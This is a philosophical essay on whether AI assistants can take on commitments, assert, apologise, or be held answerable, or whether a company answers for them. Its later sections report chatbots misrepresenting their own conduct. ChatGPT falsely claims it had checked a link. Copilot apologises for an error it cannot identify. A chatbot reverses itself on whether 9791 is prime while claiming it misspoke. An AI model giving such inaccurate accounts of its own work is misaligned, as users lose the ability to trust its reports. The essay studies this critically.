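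The difference has some practical content, since Scarafone explains stacking as having to be ready to acknowledge one's own promise. So on the encyclopedia's definition, common ground includes standing by one's own words as well as respecting the other party's.

The second theorem needs a similar repair. If $C(x,y,p)$ holds, stacking and Acceptance make it a shared commitment that it holds, and the rest of this direction follows from the first theorem. But the converse needs a further principle, that anyone committed to being committed to $p$ is committed to $p$. Geurts assumes the equivalent for belief but doesn't state it for commitments. The principle seems reasonable enough, since a man who agrees with his wife that he promised to mow the lawn can hardly deny that he owes it to her.

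Both theorems also depend on the parties being committed to each other. Geurts (2024), in *Notes to Common Ground in Pragmatics*, mentions another definition of sharing, on which two people share a commitment if both have it to some third party. On this definition, people can share a commitment without it being mutual. For example, a patient might report her allergy to a clinic on a form, and the clinic's assistant might list it in a summary for the doctor. Even if the assistant could have commitments to the clinic, it and the patient would have none to each other about the allergy.

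### What this requires of an assistant

On this account, lacking beliefs doesn't disqualify an assistant from being a party to common ground. The man selling the car is committed to a claim he disbelieves, and Fred would still be committed to Wilma to mow the lawn if he had promised without intending to. If an assistant can have commitments, it can have them without the matching mental states.

However, commitment without belief would undermine an inference that people rely on. Geurts suggests that commitment normally comes with belief, at least where the belief would matter in practice, and he regards liars as exceptions. A patient who hears her doctor say "Amoxicillin is out, then" can therefore assume that the doctor believes it. If assistants had commitments without beliefs, all their claims would be exceptions too, though not dishonest ones.

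An assistant that can't owe anything, by contrast, is completely excluded from common ground, and Acceptance makes this exclusion broader than it first appears. Let $u$ be the user and $a$ the assistant.

1. Suppose the user has some commitment to the assistant, $C(u,a,p)$.
2. By Acceptance, $C(a,u,C(u,a,p))$.
3. So the assistant has a commitment to the user.
4. If the assistant can't have commitments to the user, the user has none to the assistant.

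The same argument works with the parties exchanged. Either the user and the assistant both have commitments to each other, or neither does. If the assistant can't have commitments, then neither the user's allergy nor the fact that the user has claimed to have it can be common ground between them.

Treating ratification as an act by the recipient that creates no new commitment would avoid this all-or-nothing result, and Gilbert's phrase allows that reading. Someone could then have obligations to a recipient who owes nothing in return. But Acceptance produces all the higher levels by turning each ratification into a further commitment. Without Acceptance, a shared commitment wouldn't guarantee common ground, and the account would lose one of its main advantages over mutual belief.

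### "I'm allergic to penicillin"

If the user types this sentence to a doctor, who spends an afternoon finding another antibiotic, and the user has invented the allergy, the doctor clearly has a complaint against them. It's much less clear that an assistant could have one. A user who lies to an assistant may get worse advice, and may wrong other people who rely on that advice. But it seems strange to say that the user has wronged the assistant, just as it would be strange to say that someone who enters a false date of birth on a web form has wronged the form.

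Still, something like a commitment seems to shape the conversation. Suppose the user later writes that they took amoxicillin last month and felt fine. The assistant might reply, "You said you were allergic to penicillin. Has that changed?" This is the kind of challenge Brandom describes, and most users would answer it.

Users have a good reason to answer the assistant's questions even if they owe it nothing, because they want sound advice. A patient has the same reason to answer a doctor, but she also has an obligation to the doctor, which would remain even if she lost interest in the advice. The user can close the window mid-exchange without owing anyone an explanation. Answering the assistant's question therefore isn't much evidence that the user is committed to the assistant.

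The assistant's "Noted" is also a doubtful ratification, since it might mean only "I hear you", which Gilbert thinks insufficient. It would be a better sign if the assistant used the claim, for instance by ruling out amoxicillin. Even a sceptical reply, such as asking whether a doctor had ever tested the allergy, would do. The assistant would then be in Barney's position with the squirrel, apparently ratifying the user's commitment without sharing it. These signs count only if the assistant can have commitments, since on Geurts's definition ratifying is a way of being committed.

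If the assistant did share the commitment, it's hard to say what it would be obliged to do for the user. The definition Harris quotes can't be right here, because it would let the user hold the assistant responsible if the user acted on the allergy and it turned out not to exist, even though the user reported it. Presumably a hearer who accepts a claim only has to act consistently with it, so the assistant would have to take the allergy into account, and say so if it began to doubt the allergy was real.

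Consistency is already demanding. Suppose the user and the assistant also share a commitment to the claim that amoxicillin is a kind of penicillin. By conjoining and closure, they are then committed to the claim that the allergy covers amoxicillin, even if neither has put the two claims together. An assistant that recommended amoxicillin would break a commitment, and failing to notice the connection would not excuse it.

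### "I'll keep that in mind"

The second turn looks like a promise, with the assistant in Fred's position and the user in Wilma's. The user normally ratifies it by moving on to the next question. But a user who replies "No you won't, you're a chatbot" has rejected the promise, as Wilma did. Users who privately doubt that a chatbot can promise are harder to classify. Scarafone explains that, on Geurts's account, an appropriate response is enough for ratification, even without awareness. A sceptic who carries on as if the promise had taken effect may therefore have ratified it.

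Acceptance implies that the user would owe the assistant something, though not necessarily much, for receiving the promise. A user who asked the assistant to forget the allergy and then blamed it for forgetting would be ignoring a promise they had accepted.

"I'll keep that in mind" might also be only a prediction that the allergy will stay in the assistant's input. Harris notes that speakers who merely predict their own behaviour can be misunderstood as promising. On Geurts's account, the sentence is a promise only if its content is one of the assistant's goals. Harris objects that Geurts insists a goal needn't be anything psychological but says little about what makes something a speaker's goal. With people, we can fall back on what they intend, but the account needs another test for a system whose intentions are in dispute, and Geurts doesn't supply one.

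Users may treat an assistant as having promised something, but this doesn't settle whether the assistant itself is committed. Geurts and Brandom give some support to the view that it does, since they describe commitments as statuses that people have because they treat one another as having them. For example, a taxi passenger has to pay and the driver has to take her where she asks, without either having to say so. A passenger in a driverless taxi also expects to reach her destination, but she would naturally complain to the company that runs it if she didn't. Her expectation shows that someone owes her a journey, but it leaves open whether the car does.

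### Tracking commitments and having them

Keeping track of commitments is different from having them, and neither guarantees the other. A court stenographer records every commitment the parties make but is bound by none of them. A father who forgets that he promised to collect his daughter from the airport still has that commitment, which is why she can be angry with him.

Software can help a model track commitments. The ledger of proposals and responses that Chen and colleagues built for their agents is a small version of Brandom's score. But an entry reading "assistant undertook to remember the allergy" doesn't create a commitment, any more than a stenographer's transcript does. For the same reason, the very low scores of the models without a ledger show that those models would often break their commitments, not that assistants have none.

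The distinction also affects an argument in a blog post by Milco, in *Deontic Scorekeeping, Commitment Laundering, and the Ring of Gyges*, which applies Brandom's picture to language models. Milco describes three kinds of people who couldn't take part in scorekeeping:

- someone who denies that their words bind them to anything;
- someone whose identity or self-awareness is too unstable for them to make commitments, but who insists on making them anyway;
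- someone whose memory is so short that each new commitment is wiped away.

Language models are most like the second, Milco argues, because they seem to stake claims but their commitments "evaporate constantly".

Keeping track of a commitment is different from having one, so a model's poor memory doesn't show that it has no commitments. If forgetting a commitment cancelled it, a father who forgot a commitment to his daughter would no longer be bound by it. A model that contradicts itself ten turns later has tracked its commitments badly, but it may still have been bound by what it said. Unstable identity is a more serious obstacle, because whoever made a commitment must still exist when the time comes to honor it.

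Milco's own example from office work better illustrates the point about having commitments. An employee gets polished reports from a model, checks them less carefully each time, and passes them on to colleagues who rely on them. Milco calls this "commitment laundering" because the colleagues treat the reports' claims as though someone stood behind them when nobody does. The reports could be accurate and consistent throughout, and the model could pass any test of its scorekeeping, but there might still be nobody who had to defend the claims.

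Tracking still matters, for a reason Harris raises against Geurts. Suppose a speaker commits himself to $p$, but through a shared delusion he and his hearer both come to think he committed himself to the opposite. On Geurts's account, the original commitment could remain, and could even be common ground, yet it would not affect what either of them did. Harris concludes that people have good reason to care more about others' beliefs, including their beliefs about commitments, than about the commitments themselves.

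A chat has some protection against this, because the user can scroll up and find the words. But if the user starts a new conversation with memory switched off and doesn't mention the allergy, the assistant's promise has no more influence on its advice than the forgotten one in Harris's example. A commitment is useful to the user only if it has a lasting effect on something that guides what the assistant does. For it to be a commitment at all, someone must be answerable to the user when the assistant recommends amoxicillin and the user complains, "You said you'd keep that in mind."

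## Whether a language model can be held to what it says

Suppose an assistant tells a user who is allergic to penicillin, "Amoxicillin is safe for you." A pharmacist who said this would have made an assertion, and the patient could hold her to it. According to Marsili's *The definition of assertion*, an influential view is that asserting something involves a commitment to its truth. If assistants can't assert, they can't take on commitments in the most common way, and a theory like Geurts's leaves them little room to be parties to common ground.

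### Why it looks as though assistants assert

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, think we should take chatbot assertion seriously, partly because chatbots seem to have the function of informing people. Chatbots give informative answers often enough that people keep using them, which helps explain why the systems still exist. According to many theories, assertion aims at truth or has the function of giving hearers true beliefs.

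Chatbots also seem to present some sentences as fact and others as fiction. If a user asks for a short story in which amoxicillin cures every disease, nobody counts its false sentences as errors. But when a chatbot gives one of those sentences in reply to a medical question, people call it a hallucination. That complaint makes sense only if the chatbot presents the sentence as fact in the reply and as fiction in the story.

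Finally, unlike talking clocks, chatbots behave much as asserters do. We expect people who assert something to defend it against reasonable challenges, to explain why they think it's true, not to contradict it a moment later, and to withdraw it if it turns out to have no support. Williams and Bayne find that advanced chatbots do all this to an impressive degree, though far from perfectly.

They collect four kinds of objection to this: that chatbots don't understand their sentences, that they lack beliefs and intentions, that they can't think about what their hearers think, and that they don't stand in the right relation to the norms of assertion. The first three concern what goes on inside the system. The fourth matters more to a theory of commitment, because a chatbot might understand a good deal and still have no commitments that others could hold it to.

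### Something to lose

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements for assertion. An asserter must produce outputs with a descriptive function, meaning roughly that they serve to describe how things are. It must also be capable of being sanctioned by the agents it interacts with, because assertion is a social practice with norms.

A language model that has only been pre-trained fails the first requirement. It was trained to produce probable text, so if it is continuing a page of quack medical advice, "Amoxicillin is safe for you" may be the right next line. Developers can then fine-tune the model for correctness, or for "groundedness", which is roughly keeping to what its sources support. After that, the same sentence counts as a failure by the standard the model was trained to meet. Butlin and Viebahn allow that fine-tuned models may meet the first requirement, but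 think these models still fail the second.

Williams and Bayne say that sanction, on this view, has three conditions. The people who talk to a speaker must keep track of its credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to how credible they find it, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. People do keep track of how reliable particular chatbots are. Some chatbots may also be sensitive to these judgments, since human ratings of their answers shape them during fine-tuning. Butlin and Viebahn think that chatbots fail only the third condition.

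Their argument for that condition uses an imaginary thermometer. It has a button that people press when a reading is wrong, and after enough presses it cleans and recalibrates itself. People keep track of the thermometer's accuracy and it responds to their verdicts, but it still doesn't seem to assert that the room is at 20 degrees. On their view, this is because it has no interest in being believed. They don't define interests, but suggest that to have them, a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something in itself or its surroundings. They see little reason to think that current chatbots do either.

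In a conference talk, *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?*, Schlangen (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by asking what a hearer gets from an assertion. If a patient tells her husband that amoxicillin is safe and he doubts it, she can answer, "The pharmacist said so." He can then go to the pharmacist, who has to justify the claim. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg calls this epistemic buck-passing. It works because the pharmacist has made a commitment, and Schlangen holds that a commitment must be able to have consequences for whoever breaks it.

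Schlangen argues that only an individual with reasons to care for itself can face consequences. A person has to keep herself going and can't come back once she is gone, whereas a chatbot is maintained by other people, who can back it up and restore it. It is also unclear whether a complaint should be directed at the model or at one running copy. He therefore calls a chatbot's claim assertion′, or "assertion prime". It can change what a hearer believes, but it doesn't entitle the hearer to that belief as a real assertion would, because the speaker faces no enforceable consequences if the claim is false. Users end up responsible for the claim without expecting to be.

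Schlangen's argument is about entitlement that comes from the speaker's commitment, so it does not rule out other kinds. A clock that has always been right gives people good reason to believe the time it shows. Similarly, if an assistant is nearly always right about which drugs belong to which family, its user may have excellent evidence that amoxicillin is a penicillin. But the user has nobody to refer doubters to, and this matters most where accuracy is hard to check.

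Schlangen lists four families of theories of assertion and says his argument works at least for those based on commitments and those based on constitutive rules. The argument doesn't obviously affect Stalnaker's theory, because a user could accept or reject "Amoxicillin is safe for you" as a proposed addition to the common ground even if nobody were answerable for it.

### What cooperative speakers owe each other

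Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, starts from the respect that people in a good conversation have for one another. His argument has six steps:

1. A cooperative speaker must have discursive respect.
2. Present language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. So they are incapable of cooperative speech.
4. Making an assertion requires the ability to pass on knowledge in the way that the most successful assertions do.
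5. That ability requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
6. So present language models can't make assertions.

Cooperative speakers, in Grice's sense, make contributions that are informative, well-founded, relevant and clear. Discursive respect is a disposition to give the other person's conversational goal its proper weight when deciding what to say, and to act accordingly. Almotahari imagines asking a lost-looking stranger at a station whether he needs help finding something. The stranger says yes and begins to explain, but the person who asked replies, "I was just curious. Best of luck!" Someone who answers this way shows no discursive respect and hardly knows how to hold a conversation.

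The argument depends mostly on step 2, which Almotahari supports indirectly. In a joint activity that depends on cooperation, someone who benefits from another's consideration and offers none in return is "mooching". So if an assistant had discursive respect for its user, the user would owe it the same. But a person who closes the tab while a chatbot is answering owes it no apology, though someone who walks off while a friend is mid-sentence owes the friend one. Almotahari concludes that the chatbot had no discursive respect for the user.

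A critic might suggest that the chatbot has a machine equivalent, a "quasi-respect" that plays the same role in conversation. Almotahari answers that anything playing that role would create the same obligation. He also explains why some users feel they ought to be polite to chatbots, comparing them to gamers who dislike hurting a virtual dog. Those gamers know that it isn't a dog, but the pretence affects how they feel.

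However, closing the tab could be harmless for either of two reasons. The assistant may give the user's goal no weight, or it may give the goal plenty of weight but be something nobody can wrong. Almotahari himself favours the idea that chatbots aren't owed respect because disrespect can't harm them, for example by making them "feel small". If that explains why users can leave without apologising, the tab case isn't evidence of how the assistant treats its user's goals. He could reply that consideration from something nobody can wrong isn't respect in the full sense. The argument would then depend, like Butlin and Viebahn's, on the premise that an asserter must have something to lose.

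He also supports step 2 more directly. Critics often say that chatbots are indifferent to the truth because they are trained to produce plausible text. This criticism is fair for a model that has only been pre-trained, but less fair for one that developers have fine-tuned for correctness, though being accurate still isn't the same as caring whether the user gets the right answer.

Almotahari's conclusion also rests on a narrow sense of "assertion". Very young children and some people with mental disabilities can't take part in cooperative speech as Grice describes it, so on this view they make assertions only in the everyday sense. A three-year-old who says there's smoke in the kitchen can pass on knowledge, but Almotahari thinks she does so in a different way. He compares language models to macaques, which inform each other by reliable signals. A language model could therefore fail to assert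 in his sense and still be useful and, in an ordinary sense, tell people things.

Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, denies that chatbots are proper communicative agents and asks for something other than respect. Monti draws on Jürgen Habermas, who held that communicating agents work towards mutual understanding and can reflect on the norms that guide them. A chatbot adapts to what its user types, but it doesn't examine its own norms and change how it acts as a result. A pharmacist who learned that she had recommended amoxicillin to an allergic patient might resolve always to ask about allergies first, whereas a chatbot that answers "You're right, I apologise" may have changed only its next answer.

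This requirement doesn't include harm, so a system that couldn't suffer might still meet it. Retraining wouldn't be enough, though, because the developer would be the one deciding what the system ought to do differently.

### Whether retraining counts as a sanction

Suppose that thousands of users report the mistake about amoxicillin and the developer retrains the model. Similarly, an employer might send a pharmacist on a course after such a mistake, but she would lose time and perhaps some pride, and would have preferred to avoid it. Retraining changes the model but need not leave it worse off, and in this respect it is like recalibrating the thermometer, which is simply a repair.

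Butlin and Viebahn's requirement concerns sanctions by the agents that a speaker interacts with. A patient, for example, can immediately stop trusting her pharmacist and tell the pharmacist so. But if a user complains about an assistant, the developer decides whether the complaint has any effect on the model.

Schlangen considers whether giving a model a recognisable name, such as "Claude", helps, since people can then stop using it or its developer can retrain it when it gives bad answers. He grants that this provides some semblance of accountability, but "only in aggregate". Scale can't be the whole problem, because a national newspaper won't notice one lost reader either, and it still makes assertions. The difference is that the newspaper bears its own losses, whereas when users leave a chatbot, the company that sells it loses money. A bad reputation also hurts the company rather than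 the model, just as a thermometer brand's bad reputation hurts the manufacturer rather than the thermometer.

An assistant might have a stake in its credibility if it had goals. An assistant that is trying to keep a user from taking amoxicillin, for example, will probably fail if the user no longer believes it. This is compatible with Butlin and Viebahn's suggestion that a system might have interests if it cares about something in its surroundings. Williams and Bayne cite experiments by Todd and colleagues, who found internal states in language models that correspond to tasks such as translating into Spanish. The researchers could start or interrupt a task by intervening on the corresponding state, so these states may play part of the role of an intention. But a system can carry out a task without minding whether it succeeds. A satnav, for example, calculates a new route every time its driver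 ignores it, but we don't think the driver has let it down.

Sanctions don't have to be felt. If a pharmacist's customers go elsewhere because they've stopped trusting her advice, she has lost something even before she finds out. Butlin and Viebahn's suggestion is consistent with this, because it treats caring as an alternative to consciousness. But it is hard to say what caring would be in a system that felt nothing, and without an answer we can't tell whether an assistant cares.

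Some people seem to make assertions even though nobody can sanction them. Imagine a dying man who tells a nurse that his will is behind the clock. He will be dead before anyone looks, so nobody can sanction him if he is lying. He has still made an assertion, and if it's a lie, he has wronged the nurse. Defenders of the sanction requirement can answer that it concerns a speaker's general capacity to be sanctioned. The man has spent his life among people who could think less of him, and he escapes sanction now only because he will die before anyone can check what he said.

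A recluse who has no use for anyone's trust is a harder case. Losing that trust might still be bad for him, just as losing access to a hospital can be bad for someone who never expects to need it. If so, he still meets the requirement. A small child is the most difficult case, because it is hard to find a robust sense in which losing credibility is bad for a toddler.

These examples don't refute the sanction requirement for adults, but they do show that someone can be answerable for a claim without ever being sanctioned for it. The dying man is answerable to the nurse although he will never face a sanction, much as a bankrupt still owes money that nobody can collect. Schlangen's principle that broken commitments must be able to have consequences can therefore be true only of types of speaker, not of each occasion on which someone speaks. An assistant's position is different from the dying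 man's, since there may be no sanction that would ever make it worse off.

This may not rule out every form of commitment. On Geurts's definition, an assistant is committed to what it says only if the user is entitled to hold it responsible. Someone holding a pharmacist responsible might demand her reasons, insist on a correction, trust her less in future, blame her or seek compensation. A user can demand reasons and corrections from an assistant, often successfully, and can trust it less, but it is much harder to make sense of blaming it or seeking compensation from it.

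### Asserting by degrees

Williams and Bayne propose treating chatbots as "proto-asserters", which have some of the features of asserters, or have them only partly. They give the example of a toddler who says "Zoo!" when asked what she did today. If her older brother gave that answer, he would clearly be asserting that he went to the zoo. It's harder to say whether she is, since she may have only a hazy grasp of what her words mean or of what other people think. Williams and Bayne say she is on the way to asserting, just as a child who can take a few unsteady steps is on the way to walking.

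The toddler doesn't clearly meet Butlin and Viebahn's conditions either. The table follows Williams and Bayne's discussion of the three cases.

| Condition for sanction | Chatbot | Self-correcting thermometer | Toddler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others keep track of the speaker's credibility | Yes | Yes | Loosely |
| The speaker is sensitive to this | Perhaps, through fine-tuning | Yes | Learns from correction, but isn't sensitive to reputation as adults are |
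| Losing credibility is bad for the speaker | Little reason to think so | No | Not in any robust sense |

On these conditions alone, the thermometer does about as well as the chatbot. Williams and Bayne reply that assertion has many other features that the thermometer lacks. It can't defend or explain its readings, switch from reporting to storytelling, or understand anything in a robust sense. They think that if engineers added these abilities one by one, we'd become less sure that the thermometer falls short of being even a proto-asserter.

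This is a good reply to the thermometer example. The thermometer lacks so much that our reluctance to call it an asserter doesn't show that assertion requires an interest in being believed. A fairer test would be a system that understood its words, had beliefs and defended them well, but had nothing to lose. People's intuitions about such a system would probably differ, and they may be weak evidence.

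Williams and Bayne apply the same approach to the other objections. Blind people can have a partial grasp of the word "red", so a system trained on text might partly understand it too. They take the probing studies to suggest that language models have states at least somewhat like beliefs. They describe the models' ability to reason about other minds as brittle at best, but think proto-assertion may require only some sensitivity to what the hearer knows and needs. They don't claim that chatbots are just like toddlers, or that chatbots are closer to full assertion than toddlers are.

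Mitchell Green and Jan Michel reject the idea of partial speech acts, holding that promising, asserting and betting are all-or-nothing. This is plausible for betting, since someone who has bet ten pounds on a horse either owes the money when it loses or doesn't. Abilities clearly come in degrees, but the commitments they produce may not. Even if an assistant is only partly able to assert, we still need to know what its user may demand when it gives wrong information about amoxicillin.

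One could fill the gap by saying that proto-assertion carries only some of the usual entitlements. The user could demand an explanation and a correction, and the assistant would be at fault, by the standards of the practice, if it provided neither. But the user couldn't properly blame it or expect it to make up for the damage. We treat small children in much the same way, but we expect them to grow into the remaining responsibilities, and nothing guarantees that assistants will.

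*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that we must either broaden our notion of responsibility or conclude that AI systems don't really speak, and that the second option would leave us with no language for what they do. It also argues that we can't make sense of our dealings with chatbots unless we attribute speech acts to the chatbots themselves. Users' responses when a chatbot is plainly wrong provide some evidence about this.

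### When users confront a chatbot

In the linguistics master's thesis *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, Erdal (2025) examines such confrontations in WildChat, a collection of a million conversations that people had with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and April 2024. Erdal identified 24 conversations in which a user recognised an error and pursued it over several turns, and analysed excerpts from six of them in detail.

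Users held the chatbot to account in four main ways:

- They told it that what they knew was incompatible with what it had said.
- They tested it with questions to which they already knew the answer.
- They suggested an explanation for the error, such as that it had hallucinated or deceived them, and asked whether this was right.
- They complained to it directly about its performance or its conduct.

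The title comes from a user who wanted a link to the driver page for an Acer laptop. After several wrong links, the user called the chatbot "mister" and complained that they now had to find the page themselves, when they had thought a robot would make their life easier. The user treats the chatbot both as a faulty appliance and as someone who ought to have done better. Erdal coins the word "socioinstrument" for things that people treat in both ways.

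ChatGPT apologised and said that the link might have changed since it last checked, but it hadn't checked anything. Erdal calls this performative accountability. When users treat the chatbot as answerable, it replies as if explaining itself, but it has no record of why it produced its earlier response. A newer assistant that can search the web might really have checked a link, and its search log could confirm the excuse. Without such a record, the explanation is only a plausible reason for the mistake.

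Erdal describes an experiment by Pütz and Esposito that shows how loosely such explanations can be connected to the facts. They asked a chatbot whether 9791 is prime, which it is, and the chatbot said no. When they asked if it was sure, it apologised, said that it had misspoken, and said that after re-evaluating the number it could confirm that 9791 was prime. When they asked again if it was sure, it apologised again and went back to its first answer. When a person says "I misspoke", we learn that she meant something else all along, but the users learned nothing from the chatbot's saying it.

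Erdal's thesis can't show how often users challenge chatbots like this, because Erdal selected the conversations to study such challenges. It also doesn't establish that a chatbot is answerable for what it says. Users' complaints matter if commitments depend on how people treat one another, but people readily find meaning in replies when none was intended. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel had people put yes-or-no questions about personal matters to someone they believed was testing a new kind of psychotherapy. The answers were random, yet participants often reported that they understood what the therapist had meant.

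People don't treat every talking machine as answerable, either. In another study that Erdal reviews, Stommel and colleagues observed a robot called Pepper giving a health survey to 36 older people. Misunderstandings occurred in every interview. The participants mostly repeated or rephrased their answers, and sometimes gave up. One person answered "ten", which Pepper heard as "naught". When Pepper repeated the question, the participant said "nine" and moved on. Chatbots are much better at producing the replies we'd expect from someone answerable, which may be why users argue with them.

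### Apologies

In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz report an apology that Microsoft's Copilot produced in October 2024. A user opened a conversation by writing that an answer from the other day had been wrong and had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry, that it understood how frustrating this must be, and that the user's trust was important to it. It then asked what the topic had been. Copilot had apologised before the user had said what the error was, and apparently with only the user's word that it had made one.

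Magnus and colleagues explain what is missing by using the philosopher Nick Smith's account of the "categorical" apology, the weightiest kind, which has twelve features. Among other things, the person apologising gets the facts right, accepts responsibility and is in fact responsible. They also identify the moral principle they broke, a principle they and the victim both hold, commit to doing better, and feel an appropriate emotion, such as guilt. At the other extreme is the rote apology, such as the recorded "We apologise for the delay" that a bank plays to customers on hold.

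Smith's list describes an ideal, so an apology can lack some of the features and still be genuine. Magnus and colleagues give two arguments for the stronger conclusion that chatbots can't give more than rote apologies. One is about language. Apologising is a speech act that expresses a first-person attitude. A chatbot uses the word "I" because its training text is full of it, but repeating other people's first-person sentences doesn't give it first-person beliefs.

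Their other argument is that an apology repairs a relationship only if each party recognises the other as a moral agent who can decide to behave differently. Chatbots often apologise just because a user complains, whether or not the chatbot did anything wrong. Even if a chatbot performs better afterwards, Magnus and colleagues say, this doesn't show that its apology expressed a decision to change.

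Magnus and colleagues assume that chatbots have neither beliefs nor intentions, which is less certain than they suggest. They also point out that many chatbots lose the context when the user closes the window, though memory stores have made this less true. But neither objection refutes the moral argument. Suppose an assistant apologises for recommending amoxicillin, and its software then saves an instruction to check for allergies before suggesting any antibiotic. That instruction would give the user all the improvement that a sincere apology promises, even if the assistant had never apologised.

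A defender of chatbot apologies might appeal to make-believe. Magnus and colleagues are willing to suppose that users get knowledge from chatbots by pretending that the chatbots make assertions. Similarly, a stargazer might tell a friend to look up from Orion's belt. Neither believes there is a hunter in the sky, but the pretence directs the friend to real stars. In the same way, pretending that a chatbot has told us that amoxicillin is a penicillin can direct us to a fact about amoxicillin. But if we pretend that the chatbot has apologised, we add only that it is sorry, which is also part of the pretence.

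Magnus and colleagues allow that apologies from better systems could be informative. A chatbot might apologise more strongly for more serious mistakes, refuse to apologise when its answer was correct, and credibly signal that it would avoid similar errors. The system would still not feel remorse or take responsibility.

The wording of a chatbot's apology may currently mislead users about how much the apology is worth. Magnus and colleagues cite research suggesting that people prefer chatbot apologies with explanatory detail and expressions of empathy, which are also the ones that sound most like a serious apology from a person. After the mistake about amoxicillin, a detailed reply could help by correcting the advice and telling the user what to do if they have already taken a dose. But if the drug has made the user ill, they may also want someone to accept responsibility, and that will have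 to be someone other than the assistant.

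## Who answers for an assistant's words

An assistant may have nothing to lose when its advice is wrong, but the company that runs it can lose money and its reputation. So perhaps the company is telling the user "Amoxicillin is safe for you", and the assistant is only speaking for it. Philosophers call this the proxy view, in which the assistant is a proxy and the company it speaks for is its principal.

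### Speaking for a principal

Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, divided the speaker's role between a machine that composes the message and a person or company that is responsible for it. He was thinking of systems like those that write driving directions. Such a program can give directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk that perhaps no human has ever considered, so in a sense it is their author. But he thought it absurd to hold a computer accountable for what it asserts or promises.

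He compares such a system to a child on an errand. Bart gives his eight-year-old daughter Lisa some money and sends her to buy whole wheat flour. He doesn't know the brands or the exact price, so he leaves the details to her. Lisa has to speak well enough to buy flour, but anyone who wonders why the family wanted whole wheat should ask Bart.

Nickel thinks there may be nobody responsible for what a talking machine says unless some law or custom makes a person or company responsible. He imagined a company whose system sells airline tickets at out-of-date prices. The company then disowns the sales because it never intended them.

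In *What Might Machines Mean?*, Green and Michel (2022) try to specify when a proxy's words count as the principal's speech act. They start with a letter from a Missouri tax office telling a resident that she paid $1,234 when she owed $1,432, and must pay the other $198. The clerk who wrote it needn't have had the complex communicative intentions that Grice's theory requires of a speaker. The letter still tells her that she owes the money, as long as the state has authorised the clerk to speak for it and the letter stays within the state's commitments. Those commitments can cover things nobody has thought about. If the state taxes income at 6 per cent, it is committed to demanding $3,000 from someone who earned $50,000, even before anyone works out the sum.

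Green and Michel think a machine could do the clerk's job if it had beliefs and objectives. They doubt that an automatic system for sending out speeding fines has objectives, and therefore that it asserts anything. One could still treat its form letter as a demand from the town that installed it. Their example of a machine that does assert things is an imaginary police robot that stops drivers, listens to their excuses and chooses between a warning and a fine of up to 20 euros. They claim only that such a robot is technologically possible.

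Suppose a clinic's guidelines tell patients with a penicillin allergy to avoid amoxicillin. When the clinic's assistant passes this on to an allergic user, it applies the clinic's advice much as the clerk applies the tax code. But if the assistant tells the user that amoxicillin is safe, it goes beyond anything the clinic was committed to. Green and Michel offer only a sufficient condition for proxy speech, so their account then leaves open whether the clinic has said anything, even though the user needs someone to answer for wrong advice.

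The clinic could fix this by endorsing in advance everything its assistant says. Green and Michel consider someone who asserted in October 2020 that Biden would tackle the pandemic if he won. They point out that once Biden had won, this speaker was committed to the claim that he would tackle it. A clinic that announced "If our assistant says it, you can take it as true" would likewise become committed to each claim as the assistant made it. Few companies would announce that, and many instead warn users that their assistant can make mistakes.

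Williams and Bayne raise two further objections to the proxy view. One is that a general-purpose chatbot has no obvious principal. A clinic's assistant speaks for the clinic if it speaks for anyone, but the company behind a general-purpose assistant has no position on which antibiotic a particular user should take.

Williams and Bayne's other objection to the proxy view relies on a distinction from Butlin and Viebahn, who accept that people can use AI systems to generate proxy assertions. Someone who reads out a script for another person is only a conduit for that person's assertion. A spokesperson with more freedom makes her own assertions about what her principal thinks, and people can sanction her if she gets it wrong. Williams and Bayne argue that if chatbots are conduits, the proxy view leaves out everything that makes them seem different from talking clocks. If they are more like spokespeople,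 they need understanding, attitudes and a stake in their own credibility, and doubt about whether they have these was the original reason to doubt that they could assert anything.

A defender of the proxy view could accept that assistants are conduits, since we can work out who answers for an assistant's words without explaining why it seems like a speaker. But a conduit passes on someone else's words, and nobody at the clinic wrote or chose "Amoxicillin is safe for you". The assistant can choose its words, as a spokesperson can, but it may lack the capacities that let us hold a spokesperson responsible for choosing badly.

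### A debt to a particular hearer

Guido Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, accepts the proxy view for simple transactions. Ordering chocolate through Amazon's Alexa is like clicking "order" on a website, and if socks arrive instead, Amazon owes the customer an apology. He thinks the view fails for more sophisticated assistants, especially ones that keep learning after they are sold.

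His main example is a hypothetical "Alexa 2.0", whose manual warns that it may need a year to adapt to its owner. The owner asks it to turn on the oven at six and comes home to cold food. Amazon would be responsible if the product were defective, but its technicians find nothing wrong and explain that Alexa still has to learn. Nobody at Amazon controlled what Alexa did that evening or could have predicted it.

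Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when people would normally look for someone to hold responsible but no one is a suitable candidate. Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in 2004. One of his examples was a self-learning lift that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting.

Löhr argues that speech creates a special kind of gap, because speakers owe things to particular people. A drunk driver who injures someone is accountable to the whole community, but if a neighbour promises to mow your lawn and doesn't, he has let you down, and normally only you can complain. Suppose Alexa promises to buy its owner a new gadget as soon as it goes on sale, and then doesn't. The owner seems to be owed an explanation, but Amazon can't find out why Alexa didn't buy the gadget; it can only check whether the program is working properly.

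Critics reply that many supposed responsibility gaps are just accidents, for which nobody has to answer. Löhr thinks this reply fails for speech, because we can hardly make sense of a promise that nobody is bound by. He concludes that we must either broaden the notion of responsibility or deny that chatbots speak, and he prefers to broaden it to cover some chatbots themselves.

Löhr's argument against holding Amazon responsible is weaker than it looks. Amazon can't predict a particular mistake, but it can predict that there will be mistakes, and its imaginary manual includes that prediction. A dog's owner can't predict which visitor the dog will bite, but we don't normally accept that as an excuse for leaving the gate open. Löhr's example also depends on Alexa learning from its owner, whereas a conversation with a present-day chat assistant doesn't change the model itself.

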